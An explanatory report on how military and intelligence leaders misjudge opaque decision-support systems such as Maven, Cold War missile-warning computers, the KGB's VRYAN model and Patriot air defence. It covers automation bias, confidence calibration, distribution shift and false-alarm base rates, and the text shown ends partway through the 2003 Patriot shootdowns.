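# How military and intelligence leaders misjudge opaque AI systems, and the errors that follow

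## What makes an AI system opaque, and how its users come to misjudge it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to sort satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and written reports, and to suggest how a commander might respond. Most of this software is decision support, which means that a person formally makes the decision. Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s, and the early ones ran on hand-made decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). A patient person could read their rules. Newer systems derive their rules from data, and many are black boxes, meaning that users can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other.

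People who cannot follow how a machine reached its result still have to decide how far to trust that result, and they decide based on what they believe about the machine. Those beliefs have sometimes been badly wrong. The known cases range from Cold War warning computers to a strike on a school and a chatbot error in 2026, and in several of them the harm had a simpler cause than a neural network that people couldn't interpret.

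### From the sensor to the commander

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military, combines intelligence from many sources and prepares targets. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video, and an analyst checks the label. A user can then select the target, compare the available ways of striking it by distance, fuel and time, and order the strike from the same screen.

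Information is lost at every step. A sensor records one place from one angle at one moment, and captures nothing under a camouflage net. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets for that reason. Similarly, a database entry can give a building's position and purpose without showing when anyone last checked them.

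The vision model then reduces a picture to a box, a label and a number. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 history of the programme, described an early version to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it. The flicker was a nuisance, but it also indicated that a detection was marginal, and a steadier display hides this. The shape of the marking also mattered, because a solid blob, unlike a box, could cover a weapon on someone's shoulder.

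Next the analyst accepts or rejects the label. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) cites Manson's book, in which one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." The next person to handle the label may not be able to tell such an acceptance from one that took ten minutes. Large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, then condense the material further. In Maven they can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. Sean Batir, as Maven's technology chief, told SpaceNews that his team dealt with commanders' demand for information partly by trying to compress it. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with language models, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding.

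The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, now circulates some reports that no person has worked on, and some of these go to the president. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the agency's label on them distinguishes machine analysis of the image from machine distribution of the result. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director who announced the label in 2025, did not mention any error rate on it.

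This compression is useful because there is too much data for people to review without software. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Some of Manson's sources also argue that Maven improves accountability, because it tags every piece of data and an investigator can retrace the steps. Those tags are more useful to an inquiry than to a commander with minutes to decide. When Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the decision cycle that had involved a human. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and people were becoming supervisors at another.

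### Three kinds of opacity

An image-recognition network is a long calculation. It takes the brightness of each pixel, multiplies and adds these numbers using millions of adjustable settings, called weights, and produces a score for each category, such as "truck" or "tank". During training, developers run labelled pictures through the network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the scores are mostly right. Nobody writes down a rule such as "a tank has a turret". The full reason for an output is the whole calculation, which an engineer can print out and still not understand. The score may depend on the turret, on track marks in the mud, or on the kind of camera that took the training pictures, and an engineer cannot tell which from good results on similar pictures. Researchers have tools for extracting explanations, but these may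 or may not help a commander.

Users can check a model whose workings they can't read if they know what a sensible answer looks like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force officer Luke Cropsey made this case for narrow uses, where people with a fair intuition about the result can second-guess the machine. When a model draws a yellow box around what it identifies as a truck, anyone can see whether a truck is there, at least in a clear picture. Users can't check a forecast of an enemy's next move this way.

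Secrecy hides a different set of facts, about how developers built a system and how it performed in tests. The people who hold these facts may understand them perfectly well. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Wood and colleagues admit that parts of their survey of military AI rest on educated guesswork. Suppliers may also lack information. Manson doubts that Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside Maven, could fully see how the military used Claude on classified networks.

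The rest of the opacity comes from the data and ordinary software around a model. Manson describes how US troops in Afghanistan in 2001 were calling in a strike when their device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. The operators needed to know about that one software step, and current systems have many more. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, as combining vision models, text-reading models, alerts based on rules the user sets, and an interface that answers questions in plain English. A wrong answer could come from any of these or from an old record in the data, and the screen may not show which. Making the vision model fully transparent would address only one of these possible sources of error.

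### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two types. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the machine, and an error of omission is failing to act, or to check, because the machine raised no alert. The British Post Office made errors of commission when it relied on a faulty accounting system and prosecuted 736 branch managers for embezzlement. Its officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were thieves than that the software was wrong. The first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, is an example of an error of omission. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts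 to hold the wheel.

Kahn and colleagues look for causes in the user, the design of the machine and the rules of the organisation. Among users, the gap between what a system can do and what they think it can do matters most. A little familiarity with a technology can produce overconfidence, and at least one study found that drivers who began with a capable system went on to trust others that might be worse. Senior people can also trust a system too much. In the weeks before the 2016 crash, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot himself and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Experiments have since measured how strongly such habits affect officers and officials.

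Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. It is hard to identify from behaviour alone, because switching a machine off can be sensible. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. That would be aversion only if the assistant was more reliable than the pilot. Special operators in Somalia had good reason to disconnect Maven's first software, since even after improvements its detections were wrong more than half the time. Yet during a live raid, one of its algorithms detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

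The 18th Airborne Corps, the army unit that developed Maven for targeting, seems to have found a reasonable middle ground. Probasco (2024) interviewed its soldiers for *Building the Tech Coalition* and found that blunt disbelief had given way to what could count as justified scepticism, with soldiers disabling algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. This works when operators can see the errors. When they can't, they have to rely on test results or the machine's own confidence score.

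### What a confidence score means

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a recogniser is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 identifications it scores at 90% are correct. Users are also called well calibrated when their trust in a system matches its reliability. A poorly calibrated system can easily lead its users to trust it too much or too little.

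Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, made in December 2021 about an experimental US Air Force target recogniser. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90 percent. A commander who trusted the confidence score would have expected nine correct identifications in ten and got two or three.

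Simpson gave these round figures in a talk and did not explain how the testers counted a correct answer, or whether 90% was an average. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% in "real conditions", but the original report describes a test, not use in the field. Simpson blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data and thought the Air Force should continue such programs.

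Simpson did not describe the program's design, but the arithmetic of a typical recogniser makes a result like this unsurprising. The last step converts the raw score *z* of each category into numbers that add up to one:

confidence in category *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) ÷ [exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + … + exp(*zₙ*)]

The confidence figure depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. With two categories, raw scores of 2.2 and 0 give 90% confidence in the leading one, and so do raw scores of −5 and −7.2. The figure therefore cannot show that a picture resembles none of the categories. Developers can use fresh test pictures to adjust the output until answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but the adjustment may fail for pictures unlike those in the test.

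Language models raise the same difficulty, though they attach no number to their answers. A hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact, is written as fluently as a true one. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that these models may also fabricate justifications, so asking for reasons is not a reliable test of an answer.

### When conditions change

The change of sensor in the Air Force test is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the conditions in which it is used. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains it to commanders with aerial photographs. A model that finds flooded buildings in Houston will not necessarily find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Makers of driverless cars deal with this by collecting more pictures,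 but armies often cannot, because Russian and Chinese missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

In the best-known figures on Maven, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures in 2026 after the school strike in Minab, Iran, and attributed the below-30% figure to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The figures therefore predate the Iran war and do not measure how Maven performed in it.

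Distribution shift may not explain the whole fall. Fog removes information from a picture, so a person would do worse too, and the 84% for analysts is an overall figure, with no separate one for fog. But some evidence suggests that unfamiliarity contributed. Soldiers told Probasco that they had seen an algorithm degrade as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it across conditions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that in February 2022 Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered new satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles. If retraining helps, the problem was at least partly a gap in the training data.

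Outsiders can't easily tell how Maven's accuracy has changed since 2024. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy improved "to meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's achievements, but gives no figures or test conditions. CSIS reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since a 2024 assessment, also without giving accuracy rates. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from a US think tank that favours faster adoption, describes the technology as mature and attributes the delay in using it to institutions. The 60% figure is very probably out of date, but no published figure has replaced it, and a figure for bad conditions, which would be more useful, is also missing.

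### How many alarms are true

A single accuracy figure also conceals something that matters a great deal to anyone who acts on alarms. Suppose a system searches many cases for something rare. Its detection rate *d* is the share of real instances that it flags. Its false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The base rate *b* is how common the thing is among all the cases. Then:

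share of alarms that are true = (*b* × *d*) ÷ [(*b* × *d*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Suppose a factory scanner checks 10,000 light bulbs, of which 1% are faulty. It catches 90% of the faulty bulbs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. That makes 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are true, even though it classifies 95% of all the bulbs correctly. If 20% of the bulbs were faulty, the same scanner, with the same error rates, would give 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, and 82% of its alarms would be true.

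The effect is strongest in warning systems, where leaders most want help, because these systems look for rare events. Whitworth told Defense One in *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) that Maven would next be used to detect anomalies, such as a truck where nobody expected one or a weapons plant that is suddenly busy. He also insisted on corroboration before anyone briefs a combatant commander or the president, and the formula shows why. If a second scanner with the same error rates re-examines the 585 flagged bulbs, it flags 81 of the faulty ones and about 25 of the good ones, and the share of true alarms rises from 15% to 77%. This works only if the two scanners err independently. Two models that read the same photograph, or two reports that draw on the same database entry, may well repeat the same mistake.

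### What a leader can get wrong

The most basic mistake is to assume that a system has checked something it hasn't. A model that labels an object as a truck has not established whose truck it is, and a platform that displays a building's coordinates may not have examined the building at all. Conversational software makes these limits harder to see. Probasco and colleagues are uneasy about demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to drones, because a friendly interface encourages people to use the software for tasks that nobody has tested.

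Leaders can also misjudge how often a system errs, and the public measures of success do little to correct them. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official explaining Maven said the best way to measure a year's progress was how quickly the models ran, and cited an 80% improvement in delay. Faster detection is a real gain for a unit under fire, but speed doesn't measure how often the detections are wrong.

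A third belief is that a system that tested well in one climate, or from one camera angle, will work well in others, where the result may not apply. Training could teach users about such limits, but it has had to catch up with deployment. In 2026 Mike Clowser, who leads the U.S. Army's training plan for Maven, said the army was fielding the system so fast that it needed to deliver instruction as quickly as possible.

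A leader may also mistake a system's confidence score for the chance that its answer is right, when the score only compares categories with one another. Even with a well-calibrated score, a leader cannot be certain about an individual case, and better engineering will not change that. Probasco and colleagues cite a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation. They respond that enough tosses will establish that a coin lands heads half the time, but will not make the next toss any easier to predict.

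## Cold War warning computers and the KGB's war-prediction model, 1979 to 1983

No one has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union, so every alarm of one has been false. American and Soviet missile-warning systems raised several such alarms between 1979 and 1983. In the same years, the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model to give Soviet leaders a monthly figure for how far their country had fallen behind the United States.

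These episodes are evidence of how people treat an alarming output when they have minutes to judge it and can't see where it came from. Researchers have since recreated that situation with AI advisers in simulated nuclear crises. The episodes don't show how often or in what way a neural network errs, because none of the systems used machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules of the warning computers, and specialists built the KGB model from factors they thought important. The episodes also leave out the worst case, because someone caught each error in time.

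### From the satellite to the conference call

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked. Satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor and compared it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Some minutes later, ground radars could pick up the missile. Other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but they are unlikely to produce a matching radar track.

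NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and another was in the Pentagon. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all three posts, so an officer at SAC could check NORAD's report of a submarine-launched missile attack against the data from the sensors.

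When the data looked ambiguous, officers held a telephone conference. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, they held a second one with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third kind, which included the president, had never taken place. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences of the first kind about possible threats to North America, or one every three or four days, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Only four incidents led to a second conference.

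A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

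### The test scenario of November 1979

According to a short history from the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was due to test new warning software on 9 November 1979 by simulating a world war on a backup system. The simulated launches appeared on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. A later document release from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, gives the number of missiles shown as 1,400. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, unlike earlier false warnings, the simulated attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

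Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real. But in less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor feeds did not match the display. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles on the way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches, though both were working normally. The officers declared the alarm false in under six minutes, by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time from the first test data to NORAD's assessment as eight minutes.

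By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. The *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO gave the allies the same account as Brown's. Brown's memo is the better evidence because he wrote it to the president within two weeks of the event, although he had reason to be reassuring.

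The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion because data from the test software had somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Brown nevertheless assured Carter that the error could not recur, because connecting the test computer without warning was now banned. Within four months, test data entered the system as real on two successive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) traces the first case to a radar computer that matched a simulated target to a real one, and the second to an operator in Australia who set a switch incorrectly. Generals were monitoring both tests, and staff quickly recognised the errors. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site, which cost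 $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The computers that analysed the sensor data were working correctly, but the equipment introduced the error afterwards, as it assembled the messages. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages, so their own screens showed no attack.

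At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Only the sensor check would have helped much in November, when the false data formed a coherent picture of an attack.

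The Pentagon's duty officer then called a second-level conference to make sure everyone knew nothing was happening. Under standing procedure, such a conference also triggered precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

NORAD spent the next three days running the same equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail in tests, though a contractor's analysis later identified it as the cause. NORAD changed the format of the filler messages and installed a display of its outgoing data. The Joint Chiefs also ordered commands not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific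 Command history released by the National Security Archive.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machine's error. They were less sure that the same people could have handled a real attack that arrived amid false data. But in 1985 testimony, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

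Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski came close to acting on one alarm. Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates a real weakness in that the man who would advise the president relied on telephone reports and could not compare two displays as the officers at the command posts could.

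### Five missiles in September 1983

The Soviet Union had less time. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015, estimates that Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. Launch-detection satellites, which did not cover all the American missile fields until 1983, raised this to about 30 minutes. Even so, Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes after confirming an attack to agree on a response and issue orders.

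On 26 September 1983 the new satellite system signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. UPI (2019) attributes the signals to sun glare on clouds.

Petrov had to judge the alarm before radar, the best independent check, was available. By the advisory board's figures, the satellites would be the only source of warning for roughly the first 17 minutes of a land-based missile's flight, until it came within radar range. He relied instead on his idea of what an attack would look like. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) reprints his later explanation: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

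Petrov's reasoning fit the evidence, since five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal and would have invited retaliation. But it depended on the false alarm showing so few missiles. If the satellites had indicated 1,400, as NORAD's screens did in 1979, the same reasoning would have counted in favour of a real attack. It would also have misled him if an enemy had opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

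### How likely a missile alarm is to be true

The formula for true alarms in the previous section shows why these officers were right to doubt such alarming screens. Suppose that a warning system would detect 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet nights. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the machine. Suppose also that in a calm period the chance of an attack on any one night is 1 in 100,000. Then the chance that an alarm is true is:

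(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.00001 × 0.99) + (0.99999 × 0.001)] ≈ 1%

In ten million such nights there would be 100 attacks and 99 true alarms, but also about 10,000 false ones. Now suppose a severe crisis, in which the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100:

(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.99) + (0.99 × 0.001)] ≈ 91%

The machine is as reliable as before, but an officer who reasons correctly should now think the alarm is very probably real. A false alarm is therefore more dangerous in a crisis, even if nobody panics. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, makes a related point about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. He thinks that if tensions had been serious, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers or done worse.

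An independent check is most valuable in these conditions. Suppose a second system with the same error rates watches the same sky and detects nothing. It would miss a real attack only 1% of the time, and it correctly stays silent on 99.9% of nights without one. Its silence therefore cuts the chance that the crisis alarm is true from 91% to about 9%. A 9% chance of attack is still frightening, but the drop is a reason to wait. As with the two light-bulb scanners, the two systems' errors must be independent. In June 1980, the errors in NORAD's message equipment were independent of those in the direct sensor feeds.

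The other weak point is the estimate of how likely an attack was before any alarm. If leaders believe the chance is 1 in 100 when it is 1 in 100,000, they will treat an alarm as 91% likely to be true when the correct figure is 1%. No sensor measures that chance, so Soviet leaders had to estimate it from politics, intelligence and, in part, a computer.

### The KGB's index of Soviet strength

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling group of party leaders, that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The model went into use in 1979 under the name VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The shorter name RYAN also came to refer to the worldwide intelligence operation that grew up around the model. Most public information about the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence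 Advisory Board, which read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials.

The model had a database of 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly represented the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The software reduced the data to a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to leave a margin. They treated 40 as the critical threshold, and by 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

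VRYAN's score for Soviet strength may not have been far wrong. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their plans required. But the KGB misinterpreted the score. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and the model could not test this assumption because it measured strength rather than intentions. The Soviet score would fall whenever the American economy grew faster than the Soviet one, whatever Washington was planning. Opacity was not the main problem here either, since even studying all 40,000 weights would not have shown a Politburo member whether Ronald Reagan meant to start a war.

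The advisory board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and it was meant to quantify something confusing. But the board could not establish how much VRYAN influenced their thinking. A partly censored passage of its report mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The board found no apparent link between the model and any military plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on it.

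The intelligence operation had clearer faults. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. The KGB made detecting signs of a coming attack its top priority. Its officers abroad had to watch the movement of gold and rare paintings on Wall Street, and banks, post offices and slaughterhouses in London. From February 1983, offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

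None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The office kept sending alarming reports because Moscow wanted them. In March 1984 it took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Reports customarily left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken such a cable for independent confirmation of newspaper stories. The board describes a cycle in which the leaders' worry led to more reports, which made them more worried. It does not explain how much of this material, if any, went into the score.

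### Able Archer and the dispute about how close war came

NATO held Able Archer, its annual drill for releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. That year's exercise tested new procedures and moved imaginary forces in several stages from normal readiness to a general alert. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

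The KGB's instructions of February 1983 named nuclear consultations within NATO as a probable stage in immediate preparations for an attack. They estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary decision and the strike. An exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons was bound to resemble what officers were looking for. NATO held such an exercise every year, so this warning sign had a high false-positive rate, and in 1983 the people interpreting it already thought an attack was plausible.

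The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years. Moscow ordered its intelligence officers in Western Europe to check for signs of an impending attack, and the London office took the order as reflecting the concern behind RYAN. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November they also suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to judge how worried they were.

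The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought American analysts had made the opposite mistake. They had noticed some of these moves, but the suspension of flights overlapped with a Soviet national holiday, and they expected a frightened enemy to mobilise on a much larger scale. In May 1984 they declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board objected to this certainty because the analysts admitted they lacked adequate information about the leaders' state of mind. The officers in charge of Able Archer had done nothing in response to the Soviet alert. The board considered this the right decision but credited it to instinct, because nobody had told the officers what the Soviet moves might mean.

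Some historians think the episode has been exaggerated. The National Security Archive quotes critics who call research on the war scare "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis" that keeps returning to the same scanty evidence. Their criticism of the sources is fair. The board relied partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who defected to Britain, and on reports that remain censored, and it presented its account as a plausible interpretation. US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war, although the board doubted that US intelligence would have seen them all.

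Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were "huffing and puffing" or really afraid, and he recalled coming to think that "maybe they are scared of us", as quoted in a posting by the National Security Archive (2013). The archive's researchers conclude that both were true. The declassified evidence supports the view that some Soviet leaders were really afraid and that some of their forces took unusual precautions. It does not establish that anyone in Moscow was about to order a launch, or that the KGB model's score of 45 out of 100 would have been the reason.

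## Two air-defence disasters: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot missiles in 2003

Someone caught each of the Cold War false alarms before anyone fired, but in 1988 and 2003 American air-defence crews fired on civilian and friendly aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

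The evidence only partly supports treating the two cases as opposites, in which the Patriot crews followed a machine that was wrong and the Vincennes crew misread or overrode one that was right. The Tornado shootdown fits this description well. But the officer whose order set off the F/A-18 shootdown apparently did not mean to fire, and the computer on the Vincennes never identified the aircraft as an airliner.

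### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's computer turns radar returns into tracks, the calculated paths of individual objects, and classifies each track as an aircraft or some type of missile. A person must authorise every launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies suggested that its rules were too "brittle" for this airspace, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous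 cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with the system and, in Hawley's view, complacent about it. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of such automation, but his arguments for caution had no effect. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

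### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The best public account of what followed is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected the aircraft. Their system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and displayed a symbol indicating that the missile was heading straight for them.

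The system had compared the track's flight profile and other characteristics with criteria in its software. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

One of the criteria was the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a ground station sends and an aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not answer. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission.

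All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If the power failure disabled all of the Tornado's IFF equipment, the Mode 1 codes would not have helped, but the inquiry still listed their absence as a contributory factor. It also thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

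A missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly equipment rarely fails. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats but did not focus on the Iraqi threat or on recognising false alarms. If they had held fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. They could not know this, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado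 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

This was an error of commission, since the crew acted on wrong advice from the machine. But the excessive trust was largely the Army's, because the crew relied on the system as far as the Army had taught them to.

### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look at each target. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

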